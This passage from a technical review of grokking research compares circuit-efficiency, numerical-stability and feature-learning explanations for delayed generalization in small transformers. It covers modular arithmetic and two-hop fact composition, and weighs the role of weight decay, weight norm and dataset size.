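C_gen therefore grows exponentially from a tiny start, which would leave accuracy unchanged for a long time. It grows faster under stronger weight decay and more slowly as the two efficiencies approach each other. Both tendencies match the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, who found that weaker weight decay and smaller training sets lengthen the delay. Real training is more complicated, because the AdamW optimizer rescales each weight's updates and a half-built circuit doesn't yet have its final efficiency.

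If weight decay does set the pace, the time it takes to halve an unsupported weight (its half-life) is a natural unit for comparing experiments. The half-life is about 690 steps in the modular addition run and 69,000 in the two-hop run. The wait between fitting the training set and answering nearly all new examples was about 12 half-lives for addition and 10 for two-hop questions, although the two-hop wait took some 80 times as many steps. Two runs on different tasks are too few to rule out coincidence, and the higher learning rate for addition would have shortened its wait even if weight decay did not set the pace.

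### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested the theory with one-layer transformers of the same size as in the earlier study, again on addition modulo 113.

**Efficiency and dataset size.** They predicted that C_mem would need more weight to produce the same logits as the training set grew, while C_gen would not. To measure C_mem alone, they trained networks on sums with random answers, which leave no rule to find. To measure C_gen alone, they used large training sets and kept only the networks in which the rotation method produced over 95% of the logits' size. The results matched the prediction but varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. The test assumes that random answers take as much weight to store as real ones.

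**Ungrokking.** A network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten random seeds per size. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the left-out sums fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the sums they still trained on stayed at 100%. On intermediate subsets, some networks settled at middling accuracy on the left-out sums, for instance around 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples.

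This is perhaps the most surprising of the four results. The networks had previously trained on the sums they now got wrong. Networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but here the experimenters had only removed examples. On the efficiency account, the networks lose the rule because storing a few hundred answers takes less weight than maintaining it.

**Independence from the strength of weight decay.** Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not change which one has the smaller penalty. The formula for a/b in the calculation above doesn't contain α at all. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the strength of weight decay would affect how fast a network ungroks but not its final accuracy. They repeated the experiment at several strengths, and the curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided.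 Networks also ungrokked on nine further tasks, from modular arithmetic and the algebra of permutations, and for most of these tasks the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

In **semi-grokking**, a network reaches only partial accuracy on new examples, long after fitting its training set. This might happen near the critical dataset size if the network ends up with a mixture of both circuits. Under the theory, this outcome is possible but not guaranteed, because the network could also settle on one circuit, as it does in the calculation with k = 2. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six were clearly semi-grokking when training stopped, including one that ended at 83% accuracy.

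Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more and then reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that such networks find several versions of C_gen in turn, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last, but they did not examine the networks' internals to confirm this. Six clear cases out of 200 is weak evidence for a lasting mixture, especially as they guess that many of those runs would have generalized fully with more training.

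### Where the critical size lies

The idea of a single critical size is too simple, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with fewer than half as many. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. It matters partly because training from scratch doesn't always find the most efficient solution. In runs on small training sets, networks that started from the rule ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights.

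Whether a network generalizes also depends on how long it is trained. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization within 40,000 steps on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 sums, and *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) put the threshold for ordinary training at around 25%. Yet the network with 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, generalized after 18 million steps. Reported figures for the critical size therefore mix the point where the circuits are equally efficient with the point below which the experimenters stopped training before the network could generalize.

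The same distinction may resolve an apparent conflict over weight decay. Nanda and colleagues also tried addition modulo 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 sums. The networks never generalized at the usual strength of weight decay, but they did at five times that strength. Nanda and colleagues suggested that such a small table is easy to memorize, so stronger weight decay is needed to make networks generalize instead. According to the later theory, weight decay affects only how quickly networks reach a result, not whether they end up memorizing or generalizing. If so, the weaker setting would have worked with enough time. The ungrokking experiments support this explanation but aren't conclusive, because they started from networks that had already learned the rule.

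A critical size also doesn't carry over from one task to another. Modulo 401, networks failed to generalize from 10% of the table, even though that is about 16,000 sums, four times as many as were enough modulo 113. With 20%, they generalized immediately. A larger modulus makes the rule harder for the network to implement, because it has to place more numbers on the circle. As with the ratio φ in the two-hop experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share of all possible examples.

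### Other versions, and the limits of the 2023 results

Two other studies describe the same kind of competition. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on a different task. As the network began to generalize, a group of six or eight units grew rapidly and took over from the rest. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to model size and found that larger networks need fewer examples to grok. Networks with hidden states of 64 numbers needed about 3,000 examples, compared with about 4,000 for those with 32.

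Early solutions can also do more than store answers. On modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that networks answered some new sums correctly before grokking. The proportion matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped, so a network that had stored 20 + 100 could also answer 100 + 20. The simple theory does not account for this partial generalization, which might also explain some of the early successes on two-hop questions.

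All four predictions come from 2023 experiments on very small transformers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds support by comparing different rules for updating weights on modular addition. After a network has fitted its training set, weight decay normally removes weight that makes no difference to the training answers. Some update rules left this weight in place, and networks trained with them memorized without ever generalizing. Across nine configurations, the amount of leftover weight perfectly separated the networks that generalized from those that only memorized.

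Varma and colleagues call the account incomplete because it depends on weight decay, and other experimenters have seen grokking without any. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. For stored facts, a more important limitation is the theory's assumption that no circuits fall between the two kinds in efficiency and generality. This is nearly true in modular addition, but a network that composes facts can apply the two-step method to some bridge entities and store the answers for others, so many more intermediate solutions are possible.

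## Arithmetic runs that question the role of weight decay

In the efficiency account, weight decay makes a network discard stored answers that already fit its training set, so a network without weight decay should go on memorizing. Nanda and colleagues saw this when they switched off weight decay. Their transformer never generalized, and excluded loss did not rise, so the rotation circuit apparently never formed. But later experiments produced late generalization without weight decay, in some cases while the weights were growing.

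### Generalization while the weights grow

Singh and colleagues used distillation, training one network, the student, on correct answers combined with the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of the table. The students learned the same operation modulo 107. Some trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 1, and others with Adam, the same kind of optimizer without weight decay.

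With 30% of the table, a network trained alone without weight decay failed to generalize in 15,000 iterations, while distilled students generalized with either optimizer. With 20%, or about 2,300 examples, networks trained alone failed with both optimizers, even after 30,000 iterations. Distilled students still generalized, though weight decay improved their final accuracy. Without weight decay, their weight norm rose throughout training.

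These results refute the claim that a network's weights must shrink before it can generalize. They are weaker evidence about how a network learns the rule without a teacher. The teacher's probabilities come from a circuit that already generalizes, so training the student to match them may directly favor such a circuit and thus replace weight decay.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, got the same outcome without a teacher and traced the usual failure to rounding. A network normally turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the right answer's logit leads another by about 16, the other's exponential is that small relative to the right answer's. Once this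 is true of every wrong answer, the computed loss is zero and the example no longer pushes the right answer's logit up. After a network fits its training set, its logits keep growing toward this point because larger logits still reduce the loss. Weight decay limits this growth, so the network keeps learning.

To test this explanation, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. If the correct answer out of 113 has a logit of 20 and the rest have 0, its probability is only 21/133, or 16%, so the network still has plenty to learn. With this change and no weight decay, a network with two hidden layers learned addition modulo 113 from 40% of the table. It did so long after fitting its training examples, and its weight norm rose substantially. With the ordinary softmax, its accuracy on the remaining examples stayed at chance.

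Removing the rounding problem isn't always enough, however. Singh and colleagues used the same replacement, and their unaided network without weight decay still failed on 30% of the table, though it may have needed more data or time. Ordinary training can also succeed without weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, 20% of very small networks learned addition modulo 10 this way, compared with 90% at a weight decay of 0.1.

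### Holding the norm still

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the weight norm directly. They trained small networks without attention on addition modulo 59, using 40% of the addition table. Without this control, the networks first fitted the training set. Their weights then shrank under weight decay, and they generalized at a norm of about 54.6. In the main experiment, the researchers let each network memorize its training examples, then rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6.

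| Norm held at | Median steps until generalization |
|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85 times) | 1,492 |
| 54.6 (1.00 times) | 4,077 |
| 62.8 (1.15 times) | 13,426 |
| 71.0 (1.30 times) | 27,925 |

Almost every network generalized within 30,000 steps, so generalization requires neither a particular weight norm nor a decreasing one. But the number of steps it took rose steeply with the norm, and with a limit of 20,000 steps the highest setting would have appeared to fail completely. Weight decay had little effect in these runs because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling immediately reversed that.

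The total norm affected the delay much less in an attention model with layer normalization, which rescales hidden states and makes the size of many weights irrelevant to the output. The two-hop experiments use the GPT-2 design, which also has layer normalization, so a falling total norm would be a poor indicator of what happens in those models.

### What efficiency means without weight decay

The best defense of the efficiency account is that it does not require the total norm to fall. Efficiency measures logits relative to norm, so it can improve while both grow. Suppose doubling a network's weights multiplies its logits by four (the case k = 2 from the previous section), and at a norm of 10 the network gives the right answer a logit of 10. Scaling the weights up to a norm of 20 would by itself raise that logit to 40. If the logit is 80 instead, the network has become twice as efficient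 while its norm doubled.

Theory gives a reason to expect this. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li for networks whose outputs scale as a fixed power of their weights. Once such a network has fitted its training set, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the right answer's lead over the other answers, relative to the norm of the weights. The loss alone therefore comes very close to favoring efficient circuits. Rounding can stop this increase early, which would explain why experimenters so often needed weight decay.

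A second method that Prieto and colleagues tried fits this reply well. They removed from each update the part that points along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (w·g / w·w) w

Here g is the gradient and w is the list of all weights. A step at right angles to w can't shorten it, so plain gradient descent with this rule never shrinks the weights overall. It also can't raise the logits by scaling all the weights up, so the network can improve only by changing the weights relative to one another. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 answered all the test examples correctly within 400 iterations, with no memorizing phase beforehand. The fixed norm in the experiment by Truong and colleagues restricts a network in much the same way.

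Other penalties can replace weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours having few nonzero weights. These networks generalized late even though the Euclidean norm of their weights rose. A penalty that favours simpler weight matrices worked too. "Efficient" may therefore have to mean scoring low on whichever penalty training uses.

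Varma and colleagues claim only that their explanation is part of the truth when weight decay is present, and these experiments don't contradict that. Extending the explanation to training without weight decay would require separate measurements of each circuit's logits and norm in a network trained that way, which Singh and colleagues' norm curves can't provide.

### How much data and weight decay shorten the wait

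Even if weight decay isn't necessary, it strongly affects timing. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The configurations combined three widths with four values each of the training share, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that didn't break down, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted this formula to them:

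T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

T is the number of steps until accuracy on new examples reaches 95%, H is the width of the network, D is the share of the table used for training, η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

Suppose a network needs 20,000 steps with 30% of the table. Doubling the share to 60% divides the time by 2^2.04, or 4.1, to about 4,900 steps. Doubling the weight decay instead divides it by 2^0.64, or 1.6, to about 12,800 steps. Matching the effect of doubling the data would take about nine times the weight decay. These are rough averages, since the formula explains 73% of the variation in log T, and weight decay matters less when data are plentiful.

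The strong effect of data is consistent with the efficiency account, in which each added example makes memorizing less efficient. The exponent for weight decay is harder to reconcile with that account. In the previous section's simplified calculation, C_gen grows at a rate proportional to weight decay, so doubling the decay should halve the wait. Part of the difference may arise because T includes the time needed to fit the training set, and because the formula was fitted without the runs that had not generalized by the end, most of which had weak decay.

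Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay. At 1 or more, nearly all configurations generalized, whatever the learning rate. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did. He conjectures that below a critical strength of about 1 the memorizing solution is stable, so the network never leaves it, however long it trains. As stated, this is too strong, because several of his configurations at 0.1 and 0.3 generalized with all five random seeds. He also says that near the boundary, chance can decide whether a network generalizes within 150,000 steps, which suggests that at least some of the failed runs only needed more training.

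Increasing weight decay further eventually hurts training. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that a four-layer network without attention generalized fastest at a weight decay of 0.001 and could not fit its training set at 0.002. Their transformer did best at 5, the highest value they tried. The two networks used different optimizers, so a weight decay value means little outside its own setup.

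### A race between memorizing and generalizing

The size of the network barely matters in Kataria's formula, but it can determine whether there is a delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division, and measured a generalization time and a memorization time for each size. The generalization time is the number of passes through the data until the model answers 99% of new examples correctly. The memorization time comes from a separate run on an equal amount of data with random answers.

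A model can be large enough to store its training set and still not grok. Song and Ye estimate that their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough to store it. Yet models with more capacity than they needed still generalized without delay, because memorizing the data would have taken them longer than learning the rule.

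Memorization speeds up quickly as spare capacity grows. In Song and Ye's fit, it takes about 1,000 passes when the data would fill 40% of the model's capacity, and about 37 when they would fill 10%. Generalization time falls more slowly at first, so beyond some size the model memorizes before it generalizes, and a delay appears. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times are equal predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.988), but the predicted sizes were about 48% too high.

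The fitted curves cross a second time because memorization time levels off in very large models while generalization time continues to fall. Consistent grokking should therefore occur only between two model sizes. This range narrows as the prime grows, and the fit predicts that it vanishes at about 168. Song and Ye still found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

This work explains when C_mem develops faster than C_gen, which is Varma and colleagues' condition, but not why a network that has memorized later changes its method. Song and Ye acknowledge that the two measurements overlap, because a model may memorize on its way to generalizing. Still, their idea fits the two-hop result at φ = 18, where the model learned to answer new II questions before it finished fitting its training set.

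### Features that change slowly

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) summarizes a rival explanation, in which the network shifts from "lazy" to "rich" learning, without two competing circuits. At first, the network keeps its initial features, the patterns its hidden units respond to, and fits the training answers by combining them in new ways. These random features are enough for memorizing but poorly suited to addition. Later, the features themselves change until they reflect the rule.

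Researchers track this change with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In the lazy phase, the table stays nearly constant, and a step on 20 + 100 might mainly affect sums that share the 20 or the 100. Once the features reflect addition, that step should also affect 60 + 60, which has the same answer.

Why would features keep changing after the network has fitted its training set? Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive an answer for simple networks that train on squared error. Weight decay always pulls the outputs slightly short of their targets, even when every answer is correct. For a network with one hidden layer and fixed features, the share of a pattern in the answers that remains unfitted is

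2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ is how strongly the current features support that pattern and λ is the weight decay, suitably scaled. With λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1.98 is 1% short, and one with Λ = 0.02 is 50% short. The remaining error then strengthens the features for that pattern, while weight decay weakens them. So weight decay has a different job here: it keeps some error alive for the network to learn from.

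The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Pracher and colleagues found this scaling in a grid of 7,560 settings for networks learning addition modulo 23, and again in a smaller grid of transformers, which don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. Under the theory, Kataria's boundary could also be the line where features change too slowly for the network to learn the rule before training ends.

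Timing doesn't distinguish between the accounts, though. The simplified competition between circuits also gives a delay proportional to 1/λ, and Pracher and colleagues point out that even linear models with fixed features can follow the 1/(ηλ) rule. All of the accounts are therefore compatible with the finding that stronger weight decay speeds up the change of method on two-hop questions.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) followed 20 networks learning addition modulo 31 through a period when training loss varied by less than 8% and accuracy on new sums rose from zero to over 90%. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training examples. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the useful features were present before the network's own output layer made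 good use of them. Slow feature learning should produce this pattern, but so would a growing C_gen that C_mem still outweighs, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A better test is whether weight decay changes how much data a network needs to keep the rule. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, the strength of a feature settles at

Λ = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

where y is the size of the pattern in the training answers and a is how strongly the remaining error builds the feature. If ay = 1, Λ settles at 0.99 for λ = 0.01 but only at 0.41 for λ = 1. Fewer examples should reduce ay, so under strong weight decay a network should need more data to keep its features above the level that generalization requires. In the efficiency account, the required amount stays the same, as long as the network can still fit its training set.

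The ungrokking experiments come close to this test, and their results barely changed with weight decay, a finding that favours the efficiency theory. However, the two theories make nearly the same predictions when weight decay is weak, and the feature theory assumes squared error, which these experiments did not use. Repeating them with squared error, and with weight decay just below the strength at which training accuracy breaks down, would distinguish the two theories.

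## Counting stored facts: why two-step recall should displace stored answers

On the efficiency account, C_gen replaces C_mem because it produces the same answers with less weight. That is easy to believe for modular addition, where one rule covers thousands of sums. Composed facts have no such rule, since a network has to memorize every mother and every birthplace whichever method it uses. Wang and colleagues argue that two-step recall still needs less weight because it stores fewer items.

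C_mem stores all the single facts and all the composed answers in the training set. C_gen stores all the single facts in its lower layers, where it looks up the first hop. Its upper layers store a second copy of each fact used as a second hop in training. In the shared data set, C_mem holds 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items. C_gen holds at most 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000, because only ID facts occur in composed training examples.

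| φ | Items in C_mem | Items in C_gen, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78,000 | 78,000 | 1.0 |
| 3.6 | 176,800 | 78,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

Both columns include the 40,000 single facts, which the model has to learn anyway. One column adds 273,600 composed answers and the other adds 38,000 second copies, a ratio of 7.2, which is φ. At φ = 1, the two circuits would store the same number of items.

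This break-even point assumes that C_gen copies every ID fact. With random sampling at φ = 1, about 37% of ID facts never occur as a second hop, so C_gen needs only about 24,000 copies. C_gen never needs more items than C_mem, because each composed example has just one second-hop fact. At very low φ the two counts are nearly equal, so which circuit is favored could depend on factors the count leaves out, such as the weights that carry the bridge entity to the upper layers.

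Real data may lie in that range. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) put the ratio at about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of Wikipedia-based questions, and generated extra facts to raise it. They cite 3.6 as the approximate threshold for slow generalization, but that is only the lowest ratio Wang and colleagues tried, and the count does not predict a threshold there.

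The count is also consistent with the failure on IO and OO questions, because copying the 2,000 OOD facts into the upper layers would raise C_gen to 80,000 items without improving any training answers.

### Two ways to add data

Adding entities at a fixed φ does not change the ratio of C_mem to C_gen. At φ = 9.0, going from 2,000 to 10,000 entities raises C_mem from 382,000 items to 1.91 million and C_gen from 78,000 to 390,000, so the ratio stays at 4.9. Wang and colleagues use this constant ratio to explain why larger data sets did not shorten the delay, measured in passes through the data.

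They present the result as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two are compatible. In modular addition, an extra sum enlarges C_mem but not the rotation circuit. An extra entity in the two-hop world brings new facts, which both circuits have to store. An extra composition of existing facts is more like an extra sum, and it does favour C_gen. One could say that a world of 2,000 entities has a critical size of 38,000 composed examples, but that number grows with the world, so φ is the more convenient measure.

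### Weight decay and the length of the wait

Wang and colleagues varied weight decay at φ = 9.0 and found that the stronger the decay, the sooner the model answered new II questions. Both the efficiency account and the theory of slowly changing features predict this result.

The results for different values of φ allow a stricter test. In the simplified competition between circuits (the case k = 2), C_gen grows at a rate proportional to e_g/e_m − 1. If every stored item takes the same amount of squared weight, the efficiency ratio e_g/e_m for composed questions is φ, so the growth rate is proportional to φ − 1. Raising φ from 7.2 to 18 should then make C_gen grow about 2.7 times as fast (17/6.2).

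The actual difference was far larger, at roughly 700,000 steps against at most 25,000. So the count predicts the right direction but, at least in this simple form, badly underestimates the effect. This may be partly because a higher φ also slows memorization. Each training step includes about as many composed examples in both settings, but at φ = 18 any particular example appears less than half as often. That would help C_gen in the race that Song and Ye describe.

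### Stored answers do not run out of room

The number of stored items is only a proxy for weight. The two might be connected if the network gives up stored answers when it runs out of space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) describe something like this. They trained hundreds of transformers and found that the models memorized until they were full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and only then began to generalize.

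The two-hop model has far more capacity than C_mem needs. Picking one of 2,000 entities takes log₂(2,000), or about 11 bits, so the 313,600 items in C_mem take up at most 3.4 million bits. The model's eight layers contain about 57 million weights, which could hold around 200 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. C_mem would fill less than 2% of that, and about 4% at φ = 18. Whatever pushes the network towards C_gen must therefore act even when there is plenty of spare capacity, as weight decay does.

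The quantity to measure is then the weight norm of each circuit, but nobody appears to have measured it for composed facts. Kataria tracked the norm of whole networks trained on arithmetic. In all 14 tracked runs with a real delay between memorizing and generalizing, the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had just memorized, and networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. But the norm of a whole network doesn't separate the two circuits, and Singh and colleagues saw arithmetic networks generalize while their norms grew.

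An experimenter could adapt the method Varma and colleagues used for addition by comparing models trained on composed questions with random answers against models that generalize fully. Layer normalization would complicate the comparison.

### Measuring storage in bits

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, estimated the amount of information models store rather than the number of items. They trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on questions about invented people, such as who Bob's mother's boss was. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four other properties, such as a birth city. The data sets covered between 1,000 and 250,000 people.

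The estimate takes the information a perfect model would store and subtracts what the trained model is missing. Naming Bob's boss among 10,000 people takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. A model that gives the right person a probability of 1/2 is 1 bit short, so it counts as storing 12.3 bits. A model that gives everyone equal probability counts as storing none. Johnston and colleagues sum this over all facts and add the information about which names exist. On single facts, their models stored up to about 1.6 bits per parameter, somewhat below the 2 bits that earlier work found.

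For two-hop questions, the total depends on how the model produces its answers. Johnston and colleagues derived formulas for three possibilities. For 10,000 people, leaving out names and the four other properties, the formulas give:

| Method | What the model stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same facts for both hops | Each fact once | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
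| Use separate facts for each hop | Each fact twice | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Store composed answers | 17 × 17 answers per person | 38 million | 19 million |

The second method corresponds to C_gen and the third to C_mem. When models answered without written steps, the results across model and data sizes best fitted a limit of 2 bits per parameter if each fact was counted twice. When models first wrote out the intermediate person, the results were consistent with storing each fact once. This is the most direct evidence that latent two-hop recall needs a second copy of each fact, as Wang and colleagues assume.

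However, the fit is rough. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that they are testing the 2-bit limit and the storage method together, and that their results follow curves rather than the straight line a fixed limit implies. Their own limit for single facts was 1.6 bits. At that limit, some models should not be able to hold as much as the two-copy method implies.

Tests on new questions support the same conclusion. The models could answer a question left out of training if other training questions had used both of its facts in the same positions, but they failed if either fact had never occurred in its position. These failures included OI questions, which standard transformers do eventually learn on the shared data set, so these small models may not be typical in every respect. Trained linear probes, however, showed no clear difference between models that composed facts and models that stored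 answers.

### When the cheaper method loses

Johnston and colleagues also kept small models memorizing by reducing the number of relations from 17 to four while keeping ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. Improving one composed answer then lowered the total loss 2.5 times as much as improving one single fact. The models memorized composed answers until they reached capacity, hardly learned the single facts, and failed on every kind of held-out question.

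These models could have performed better by composing, but to make room for the single facts they would first have had to get some stored answers wrong, which would have raised the loss. Spare capacity therefore seems to matter in a different way from the one Morris and colleagues describe. A large network has room to build C_gen while C_mem still answers the training questions, and a full network does not.

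But the experiment changed two things at once. With 17 relations, stored answers take 8.5 times as many bits as two copies of each fact, but with four relations they take only twice as many. The models may have kept storing answers partly because composing would have saved fewer bits.

### Starting with small weights

The outcome also depends on the initialization scale, the typical size of the random weights a network starts with. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, using arithmetic operations instead of stored facts. Four symbols stood for +5, +1, −2 and −8, and the network had to apply two of them in turn to a number.

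Training included 15 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols. For one of these, −2 followed by −8, the researchers deliberately gave wrong answers, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They then tested the pair they had left out, −8 followed by −2. A network that composes the two operations subtracts 10, while one that has stored each pair as a unit and treats both orders alike subtracts 6.

Networks with small initial weights subtracted 10, and those with larger ones subtracted 6. With still larger initial weights, deep networks failed even on pairs they had practised. Zhang, Lin and colleagues again explain the results by counting what each kind of network has to learn. A network that composes has to learn four operations, one that ignores order has to learn ten pairs, and one that finds no pattern has to store every example. They argue that a network with small initial weights has to build up its capacity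 during training, so it tends to settle on the method that needs the least capacity.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, dropped the wrong answers and also varied weight decay. Networks with small initial weights and strong decay handled unseen pairs. Those with large initial weights and weak decay failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. Networks with intermediate settings succeeded only on familiar pairs.

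The 2025 study also measured the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. This is roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses, and it fell as networks moved from memorizing to composing. Unlike a count of facts, stable rank describes the weights themselves. But it can't replace the norm, because doubling every weight doubles the norm and leaves the stable rank unchanged.

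### Applying weight decay for part of the run

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) asked when during training weight decay is needed. His small transformers learned eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols and had to apply two in turn. They trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs for 20,000 steps. When Ali restricted weight decay to a quarter of the run, he made it four times as strong to keep the total equal.

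| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| All | 91% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |

The last row fits the efficiency account well. These networks had presumably memorized their 720 training examples long before step 15,000, and weight decay still moved most of the networks to the general method. The third row fits too, if nothing removes stored answers once weight decay has stopped.

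It is harder to explain why starting the first window just 400 steps later raised accuracy from 15% to 93%, since the two windows share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps. Under the update rule Ali gives, weight decay would also shrink an unsupported weight by only about 6% over the whole run. That seems too little for C_mem to fade away, so either the experiments used a different rule or something else caused the change. Ali found no such window in modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked better.

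Ali's results also qualify the advice to start with small weights. With moderate starting weights, all 12 runs reached at least 84%, but at about half that scale, only eight of 12 exceeded 50%. He thinks the general method develops more slowly from small weights, so some runs end before it forms.

### Cheap solutions that skip the bridge

Weight decay favours low rank as well as low norm. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, build on a known result for a network that multiplies two weight matrices, E and P. Among all pairs whose product is W, the smallest possible value of

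½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²)

is the sum of the singular values of W, where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared weights in E. This makes it cheaper to reuse a pattern than to store a new one. If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cost is 2. If both rows are (1, 0), the cost is only 1.41, although the entries are just as large.

Lin and colleagues tested this on stored facts. They trained models on single facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself, but on no composed examples. Accuracy on composed questions was near 100% when each subject had one possible bridge and fell as that number rose to nine. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy.

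In the simplest case, however, the models used a shortcut that needed less storage than two-step recall. They linked each subject directly to its final answer, using a pattern that the subject shared with its bridge. This shortcut gives correct answers even to questions absent from training, so success on new questions does not by itself prove that a model recalls the bridge first. The shortcut would help much less in the shared data set, where each subject leads through 20 bridges to as many as 400 answers.

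## The 2025 experiment with four kinds of test question: a third phase

A model can fail an OO question at either hop, and a low score doesn't show which. The 2024 experiment had no other test with OOD facts. In 2025, Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate test for each of the four kinds of question, and reported the results in the NeurIPS paper *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*

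The 2025 experiment used the same data recipe, 8-layer model and weight decay of 0.1, but 1,024 examples per step instead of 512. The model first fits its training set (Phase I), then learns to answer new II questions, as in 2024 (Phase II), and then, even more slowly, OI questions (Phase III).

Accuracy on IO and OO questions never rises much. In the Anna and Carl example, the model learns to give the birthplace of Anna's mother and, much later, that of Carl's teacher. It never learns to give the employer of Anna's mother or Carl's teacher, although both are Beth and the model has memorized "Beth, employer, Fenwick". Ye and colleagues saw the same order with three-hop questions and in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the larger model's OI accuracy fluctuated a lot.

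This is consistent with the 2024 report that OOD generalization never appeared, because that finding was based only on OO questions. Wang and colleagues' explanation for the failure also allows for success on OI questions, since the lower layers store "Carl, teacher, Beth" and the upper layers store "Beth, birthplace, Delft".

That explanation doesn't predict the delay. If both facts are in the right layers by the end of Phase II, the model should be able to answer OI questions as soon as it can answer II questions. Ye and colleagues attribute the delay to the hidden state for Beth, which at first depends on whether the model reached her from Anna or from Carl. At that stage, the upper layers have learned to use only the state that comes from Anna.

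Zhang and colleagues reproduced the whole pattern in August 2026, in the long run described earlier. OI accuracy rose later than II accuracy and passed 80%. Phase III is therefore not specific to one group's run, but it was still incomplete after 3.5 million steps.

### What each phase needs from the data

Ye and colleagues then changed the training data to see which parts of it each phase depends on. The composed examples still used only ID facts.

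| Training data | New II questions | OI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Composed examples, all single facts | learned | learned later |
| Composed examples only | learned, after a longer wait | no test possible |
| Composed examples, ID facts | learned sooner | no test possible |
| Composed examples, OOD facts | learned | near chance |
| Composed examples, all single facts, but some ID facts never used as a second hop | learned, except those that need one of these facts in the second hop | learned |
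| 80% ID facts, 20% OOD facts | learned | learned |
| 50% or 30% ID facts | learned | stay low |

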